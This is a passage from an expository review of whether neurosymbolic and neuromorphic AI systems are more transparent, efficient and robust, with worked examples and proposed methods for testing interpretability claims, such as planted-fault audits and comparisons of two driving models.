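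Learning from little data is no advantage if the system learns a reasoning shortcut. Marra and colleagues describe a system that receives images of three handwritten digits and is trained only to satisfy the rule that the first two add up to the third. It can do so by classifying every image as 0.

Rules are most clearly useful when the goal is to comply with them. For example, a protein designer may need a molecule with a given electric charge and a limited number of certain amino acids. Marra and colleagues report that purely neural methods can struggle to meet several such requirements at once, which has led researchers to add explicit constraint reasoning. Anyone can then check the finished sequence against the requirements, even without understanding the network.

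The reasoning itself takes extra computation. Enforcing a rule whenever the system runs may take much more computation than encouraging compliance during training, because training can use approximations that are quick to compute. A neurosymbolic system can therefore need less data and still use more energy. None of the results here measures both data and energy use.

### Recording spikes and membrane potentials

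When neurons spike rarely, a list of their spikes is a compact record of their activity. Suppose a chip has 10,000 neurons and runs for 100 steps at a firing rate of 1%. A table with one bit for each neuron at each step takes 125 kilobytes. A list of the 10,000 spikes, each with a 14-bit neuron number and a 7-bit time, takes about 26 kilobytes. Above a firing rate of about 5%, the list is larger than the table.

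A conventional network with 10,000 units and 8-bit outputs produces only 10 kilobytes to record per input, because each unit outputs one value. The list of spikes also omits the membrane potentials, which show how close a silent neuron came to firing. Recording those at 24 bits each would take 3 megabytes. On a deterministic digital chip, an inspector could recompute them, but only with access to the input, the weights and the starting state.

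### When the chip differs from the model that was studied

Some neuromorphic chips can learn as they operate, so even a complete record of a network can go out of date as its weights change. Training on the chip can also save energy. *All On-Board* (2026) trained a pole-balancing controller entirely on a Loihi 2 chip and reports that this was more than 1,000 times as energy-efficient as training on an ordinary processor.

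For example, suppose a neuron has a threshold of 1, no stored potential, and two inputs with weights of 0.6 each. It fires only if both inputs do. If learning raises one weight to 1.1, that input can make the neuron fire on its own, and the old explanation is out of date. Engineers can switch learning off, but then the system stops adapting. They can also save the weights at regular intervals, but then the system needs repeated inspection. Any conventional network that continues to learn after deployment has this problem too.

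Transferring a trained network to a chip can also change it. Meszaros and colleagues trained networks with 32-bit weights, then converted the weights to 8 bits for Loihi 2 and limited signal delays to 62 time steps. One type of network averaged 72.1% accuracy in simulation and 67.9% on the chip, while another went from 88.8% to 90.9%. The chip figures come from one training run each and the simulated ones from five, so chance may explain some of the differences. Even when accuracy is similar, individual neurons may behave differently, so explanations should be computed on the 8-bit version, which digital hardware can reproduce exactly.

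Analogue chips do not allow exact reproduction, because manufacturing makes their components slightly different from one another. Gebregiorgis and colleagues include in neuromorphic engineering circuits and materials whose physical properties imitate neurons. The leaky unit from the first section, which receives 0.4 at every step, reaches 1.084 at step 3. It fires at that step if its threshold is 1, but at step 4 if its actual threshold is 1.1. Yu and colleagues' results show that small shifts in timing can matter a great deal, though random variation is less dangerous than deliberately chosen shifts. An explanation computed in simulation would therefore need to be checked on each chip.

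### What a chip lets an inspector read

Nesbit and colleagues used Loihi 2's built-in probes to measure running time, memory use and the total number of spikes and neuron updates. These figures help engineers find where energy goes, but a spike total doesn't show which neurons fired. The chip can also be set to output only a yes-or-no decision about a fault, so the user doesn't see how unusual the sound was.

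More detailed access may be possible, but it would take more time and energy. When inputs arrived over Ethernet instead of being loaded beforehand, the board took 281 microseconds per sound instead of 48, and total energy rose from 0.82 to 4.55 millijoules. Continuously sending out internal states would add more traffic. The chip saves energy by keeping data where it is used, and detailed monitoring requires moving that data. Inspectors could limit the extra time and energy by recording only a sample of inputs.

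Auditing also depends on access to software. Meszaros and colleagues published most of their code, but their Loihi 2 implementation is available only to members of Intel's research community. An auditor without membership could study the published training code but could not easily repeat the test on the chip.

### Do the three properties go together?

Nesbit and colleagues' autoencoder provides the clearest evidence that efficiency and transparency can vary independently. When the same integer version ran on Loihi 2, a GPU and a conventional processor, its energy use above idle differed by a factor of up to 474, but the same explanation of its arithmetic would apply to all three. Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers are unusually readable but need far more computing power than comparable dense models.

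Robustness also varies independently of transparency. Theilman and Aimone's solver can keep working after losing many neurons, but this doesn't help people understand the remaining ones. A fully readable rule can depend on a detector that fails when its input is slightly noisy.

One design choice can affect energy use, robustness and transparency together. Very sparse activity can save energy and, if it is sparse enough, may also make units easier to interpret. An explicit rule can help a system handle longer problems while keeping its answers traceable, if the symbols are right. Other choices improve one property but worsen another. Redundant neurons protect against damage, but they also mean that removing one neuron gives weaker evidence of what it does. Detailed monitoring uses some of the energy the chip was meant to save.

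## How to test a claim of greater transparency

Transparency, unlike energy use, has no unit of measurement. Researchers can still test whether one architecture is easier to understand than another by giving people the same tasks on comparable systems of each kind. The tasks could include predicting what a system will do, finding the cause of a mistake, or judging when to distrust an answer. Researchers have rarely made such comparisons.

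### How often researchers test the claim

In *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, Michel--Delétie and Sarker started from more than 10,000 conference papers from 2021 and 2022 and selected 54 that used neurosymbolic methods to make AI more trustworthy. Fifty-two focused on interpretability, but the review names only five with user studies. It also reports that researchers don't often check whether the explanations match how the system actually decides.

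*Symbols and Neurons*, by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, covers 273 studies published up to mid-2025 that use rules, programs or other symbols to explain or constrain deep networks. It calls studies with human subjects "scarce" and finds that evaluation methods vary widely.

Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, graded the explainability of 191 neurosymbolic studies. They rated 74 as low, 110 as medium-low, three as medium, one as medium-high and three as high, which put 96% in the bottom two grades. They judged for themselves whether a person could read what passes between the neural and symbolic parts and follow the decision. A system by Marconato and colleagues reasons with explicit rules, but Zhang and Sheng gave it the lowest grade because a neural network supplies its concepts. A reviewer who cared mainly about the rules could have graded it much higher. The three studies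 with the top grade all use logical neural networks, in which each neuron corresponds to an element of a logical formula.

*Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) assessed 59 language systems on five promises, including interpretability. Systems with logic compiled into the network met the most promises. But over 80% of the studies lacked source code or details of the computing environment, which makes independent tests difficult. When two researchers screened a sample of papers for inclusion in the review, their agreement score was only 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

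The problem extends well beyond neurosymbolic AI. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with terms that suggested human testing, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a human study. This is probably a large undercount, because the published search terms include phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human feedback" but leave out "user study" and "participants". Suh and colleagues also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, of which one in five included a test with users. That figure is probably closer to the true rate for prominent work.

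Some of the papers without a human study argued that they didn't need one because their method was explainable by design. *Introducing the Neuroexplicit Models Blog* (Lee, 2025) similarly claims that explicit components "inherently induce interpretability". Suh and colleagues reply that a designer cannot know whether an explanation is clear until someone else has understood it.

Many of the human studies were weak too. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Some asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, which does not show whether they could predict what the model will do.

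### How explanations affect people's decisions

Seeing how a model works can make people worse at catching its mistakes. Stan and colleagues describe experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues with 3,800 participants, in which people who saw a transparent model were less able to detect and correct its large errors, probably because they had too much information to process and stayed too close to the model's answer.

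Michel--Délétie and Sarker cite other mixed results. Explanations can help novices work with an AI system but may not help experts. In one case, people working with an AI system decided faster but less accurately when it gave explanations. Even explanations that are not useful can make people more willing to accept a system.

A rule's wording also matters. "Stop unless the light is green and the road is clear" is logically equivalent to "stop if the light is not green or the road is not clear", but a reader may find one easier to apply. Stan and colleagues cite research showing that a rule's logical form affects how well people understand it, and that linking its terms to familiar concepts in the field can help. They also cite a review of twenty cognitive biases that can distort how people interpret rules. These findings concern explanations and rule-based models in general, so they do not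 show whether a neurosymbolic or spiking system is easier to understand than a matched conventional one.

A study of people's decisions should measure how often they accept right answers separately from how often they reject wrong ones. Suppose a system that chooses between "stop" and "go" is right in 95 of 100 cases. Without explanations, people accept 90% of its right answers and catch 60% of its errors. With explanations, they accept 98% of the right answers but catch only 20% of the errors. Their final decisions are then correct in 0.98 × 95 + 0.2 × 5 = 94.1 cases on average, up from 0.9 × 95 + 0.6 × 5 = 88.5. Overall accuracy improves even though people become much worse at rejecting the system's errors. Since 100 typical cases contain only five errors, a study of distrust needs to include extra cases that the system gets wrong.

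### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable in themselves, instead of black boxes with explanations added afterwards. Added explanations can mislead because they may not reflect how the model works. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide on loans and a simple decision tree to explain its decisions. If the two agree on 90% of applicants, the tree's reasons lead to a different decision from the network's for one applicant in ten. Even when they agree, the network may have reached its decision in a different way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* makes this point about logical rules extracted from trained networks, which often approximate a network's decisions without describing its computation.

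Rudin's argument favours neurosymbolic systems that use rules to derive their answers, rather than only to explain them afterwards. But it applies equally to the concept extractor, so a driving system with readable rules and an opaque "red light" detector would only partly meet Rudin's standard.

Gilpin and colleagues reply that added explanations are acceptable if users know their limits. Like Lipton, Stan and colleagues point out that rules can be hard to follow too, since a decision tree ten levels deep can overwhelm a layperson. Marra and colleagues add that explanations may be optional where people already have enough reason to trust a model.

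The more heated dispute is about accuracy. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. One reason to think so is that many differently structured models often fit the same data about equally well, so at least one may be simple enough to understand. Many of the neurosymbolic papers that Michel--Delétie and Sarker reviewed claimed the best results yet on their task, which supports Rudin's view. However, leading conferences are more likely to accept papers with good results, so this sample probably makes the trade-off look smaller than it is. Stan and colleagues report that systems combining neural and symbolic parts often match conventional networks on artificial puzzles, but some lose a few percentage points on real-world data.

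Conventional networks can also gain built-in explanations at a small cost in accuracy. Lee gives the example of B-cos networks, which replace the usual weighted sum with

output = ‖x‖ × |cos θ|^B × sign(cos θ)

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector and θ is the angle between the input and the unit's weights. With B = 2 and an input of length 1, a cosine of 0.9 gives an output of 0.81, and a cosine of 0.3 gives only 0.09. Training therefore pushes the weights to line up with the input patterns that matter. For any given input, the whole network reduces to a single linear map, which shows how much each part of the input contributed.

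Whether interpretability involves a tradeoff also depends on what researchers hold constant. A comparison at equal accuracy would not show the main drawback of Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers, which is that they need more computing power.

### A fair comparison

A test of an architecture should combine several checks, because a system can pass some without being understandable. The table shows what each check involves for the three kinds of system.

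| Check | Conventional network | Spiking network | Neurosymbolic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the systems | Provide the same rules and concept labels in training | Use the same layers and train from scratch | Count the rules as extra information |
| Compare named parts with labelled data | Search for each concept with a probe | Decide beforehand whether counts or timing carry the concept | Read the extractor's outputs |
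| Intervene | Patch or remove internal activity | Change spikes and track the membrane potential | Change the image as well as the concept |
| Use random weights and new seeds | Reset all the weights | Reset the weights but keep the firing rate similar | Reset the extractor and keep the rules |
| Measure the explanation | Count features and connections | Count neurons at each time step | Count concepts and rule conditions |
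| Plant a fault | Alter the training data | Alter the same data | Alter the same data and leave the rules alone |

Two systems cannot always be tested on the same task. *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (2025) compared the interpretability of two neurosymbolic approaches but tested them on different tasks, because one could handle only classification with a limited number of features, while the other relied on language models and was unsuited to tables of census data. The paper maintains that its experiments are sufficient for its conclusions. But a decision based on a dozen census entries is easier to explain than one based on a page of text, so the tasks could account for any difference in interpretability.

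Extra information can bias the comparison too. A neurosymbolic driving system is given a traffic rule and perhaps some concept labels. If it is easier to understand than a conventional network that has neither, the reason may be the extra information rather than the architecture. A fairer comparison would include one conventional network trained with the rule as a semantic loss and another trained to predict the labelled concepts alongside its answer. Steerling-8B, the language model by Madsen and colleagues, shows how much concept labels can improve the interpretability of a conventional transformer.

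The systems being compared should learn from the same data and reach similar accuracy. If they need different sizes to do so, the researchers can train each design at several sizes and compare the versions with equal accuracy. A spiking network should not start from a conventional network's weights, because it might inherit readable units that spiking did not produce.

### Are the names right, and do the parts matter?

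The next check is to compare each named part with human labels, on familiar data and on combinations absent from training. The rsbench suite by Bortolotti and colleagues provides tasks and measures for this check and also works for conventional networks.

In a neurosymbolic system, the concept names are part of the design. In a neuromorphic or conventional network, the researcher has to find a unit or pattern of activity that matches each concept, which can produce false matches. With 1,000 spiking neurons and ten ways of reading each one, there are 10,000 candidates for "pedestrian", and some will match a small set of labels by chance. The researcher should therefore choose the best candidate on one set of images and score it on another.

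Failing to find a unit that matches a concept does not prove that the concept is absent. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice between neurons, features and larger groups as a hypothesis to test. They cite research on the brain's prefrontal cortex in which scientists excluded the neurons that individually responded to information about a task and could still read that information from the remaining neurons as a group.

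Before intervening on a named part, the researcher should write down what they expect to change and what they expect to stay the same. For instance, if a unit in a self-driving car represents pedestrians, removing it should stop the car from reacting to people without changing how it reacts to red lights. If the car stops reacting to both, the unit affects its behavior but is misnamed.

In a neurosymbolic system, the informative test is to change the image rather than the concept. In a spiking network, an effect that appears three time steps after a spike is deleted may come from stored potential, so the prediction needs to specify when the effect should appear.

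### Random weights, new seeds and length

Running the same analysis on a network with random weights shows how much of an explanation reflects what the network learned. Suppose an engineer randomizes the weights of a driving system's extractor but leaves the system's rules in place. The system may still produce the trace "red light, therefore stop", just as readable as before, even though the extractor can no longer recognize traffic lights. Any measure that gives this system a good score is measuring the format of the explanation.

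Random weights can also silence much of a spiking network, as happened in *Rare Events, Real Signals*. Adjusting the thresholds to keep the firing rate similar would make the random network a better control.

Researchers can retrain a network with new random seeds to test whether a finding applies to the architecture or only to one trained network. The units will usually differ between runs, so researchers should look for recurring roles. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly consistent across training and model sizes even when different components implement it.

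The length of an explanation is meaningful only at a fixed level of faithfulness, because leaving things out shortens any explanation. One option is to count the items an explanation needs to predict 95% of an intervention's effect. Five spiking neurons over ten time steps can contribute up to 50 items, whereas five conventional units contribute five. Unnamed items also need descriptions, which add to the length. Stan and colleagues cite the classic estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory, though grouping related conditions under one concept lets them manage more.

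### Can auditors find a planted fault?

The most direct test is to hide a fault in each system and ask auditors to find it. For example, the test's designers could train all the systems on data in which the car never stops for cyclists at night. Putting the fault into a written rule would favour the neurosymbolic system, because anyone could find the fault by reading the rule.

Some auditors should receive a system without a fault, so that false alarms count against a method. Another group should see only inputs and outputs. If this group finds the fault as often as the auditors who can see the internals, that access has not helped.

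Readable symbols help most when someone already knows that an answer is wrong. In one case from Stein and colleagues, the list of symbols made it easy to trace a wrong answer to a green cylinder whose material the system had misidentified. Auditors have a harder task when they do not know which answers are wrong, or whether there is a fault at all.

Such a test needs more people than most studies have used. If 60% of auditors find the fault in one system and 80% find it in another, a study needs about 80 auditors per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With three experts per system, the evidence is weak even if all three find the fault in the system claimed to be more transparent and none find it in the other. If three of the six could have found the fault in either system, random assignment would put all three on the system claimed to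 be more transparent one time in 20.

AI agents can make larger tests affordable, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have used them as auditors. But an agent may find a fault using explanations that people cannot follow, so its success does not show that people can understand the system.

### Two driving models with the same answers

An example with invented figures shows what each check can detect. Models A and B are neurosymbolic systems that follow the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian; otherwise go". Engineers test both on the same 1,000 images.

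| Scene | Images | Concepts reported by A | Concepts reported by B | Answer from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green light, no pedestrian | 400 | neither | neither | go (right) |
| Green light, red shop sign, no pedestrian | 50 | red light | red light | stop (wrong) |
| Red light, no pedestrian | 150 | red light | red light | stop (right) |
| Green light, pedestrian | 400 | pedestrian | red light | stop (right) |

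Both models give the right answer on 950 of 1,000 images (95%). Model A also gets both concepts right on 950, but Model B does so on only 550 (55%) because it reports every pedestrian as a red light. An extractor that never reported anything would score 45%.

Models A and B match on task, data, size and accuracy, and no comparison of their answers on these images would distinguish them. Checking their concepts on a random sample of 20 labelled images would be enough to show the difference, since A would get a concept wrong on about one image and B on about nine.

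Changing the rule has an even clearer effect. If the car becomes an ambulance that stops only for pedestrians, A is right on all 1,000 images, because mistaking a shop sign for a red light no longer matters. B drives on in all 400 scenes with a pedestrian, so its accuracy falls to 60%.

An intervention distinguishes the two models only if it changes the image. Setting "red light" to false in the reasoning layer has exactly the predicted effect in both. Suppose instead that the engineers edit the pedestrian out of the last 400 images. A's explanation predicts that the car will now go, and it does. B's explanation attributes the stop to a red light, so it predicts that the car will still stop, but the car goes in all 400.

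Resetting the weights would show that both models had learned something, but not which had learned the right concepts. Retraining with new seeds would be more informative, because A and B could be two runs of the same design, and training on answers alone doesn't favor either outcome. If half the runs turned out like A and half like B, the average concept accuracy would be 75%, although no single run would have that accuracy. But the runs would disagree on the scenes with pedestrians, and BEARS relies on this kind of disagreement as a warning sign.

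Comparing the models by explanation length favours B, the worse model. In both models, one concept explains each "stop", but B's overall behaviour can be described by one condition, "stop if there is a red light", while A's requires two.

The audit has to include right answers, because auditors who review only the wrong ones will see the same 50 shop signs and the same explanations for both models. If they instead review five random images with B's explanations, they have a 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, chance of seeing at least one misread pedestrian.

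If B were a conventional or spiking network with no named outputs, it could treat pedestrians and red lights alike without making any explanation false until someone named the unit that detects both. A probe might identify pedestrians with 95% accuracy from an early layer even if later layers merged them with red lights, so checking the probe against labels would not reveal the confusion. To find it, the engineers would have to change the activity the probe reads and see whether the network's response to pedestrians changed separately from its response to red lights.
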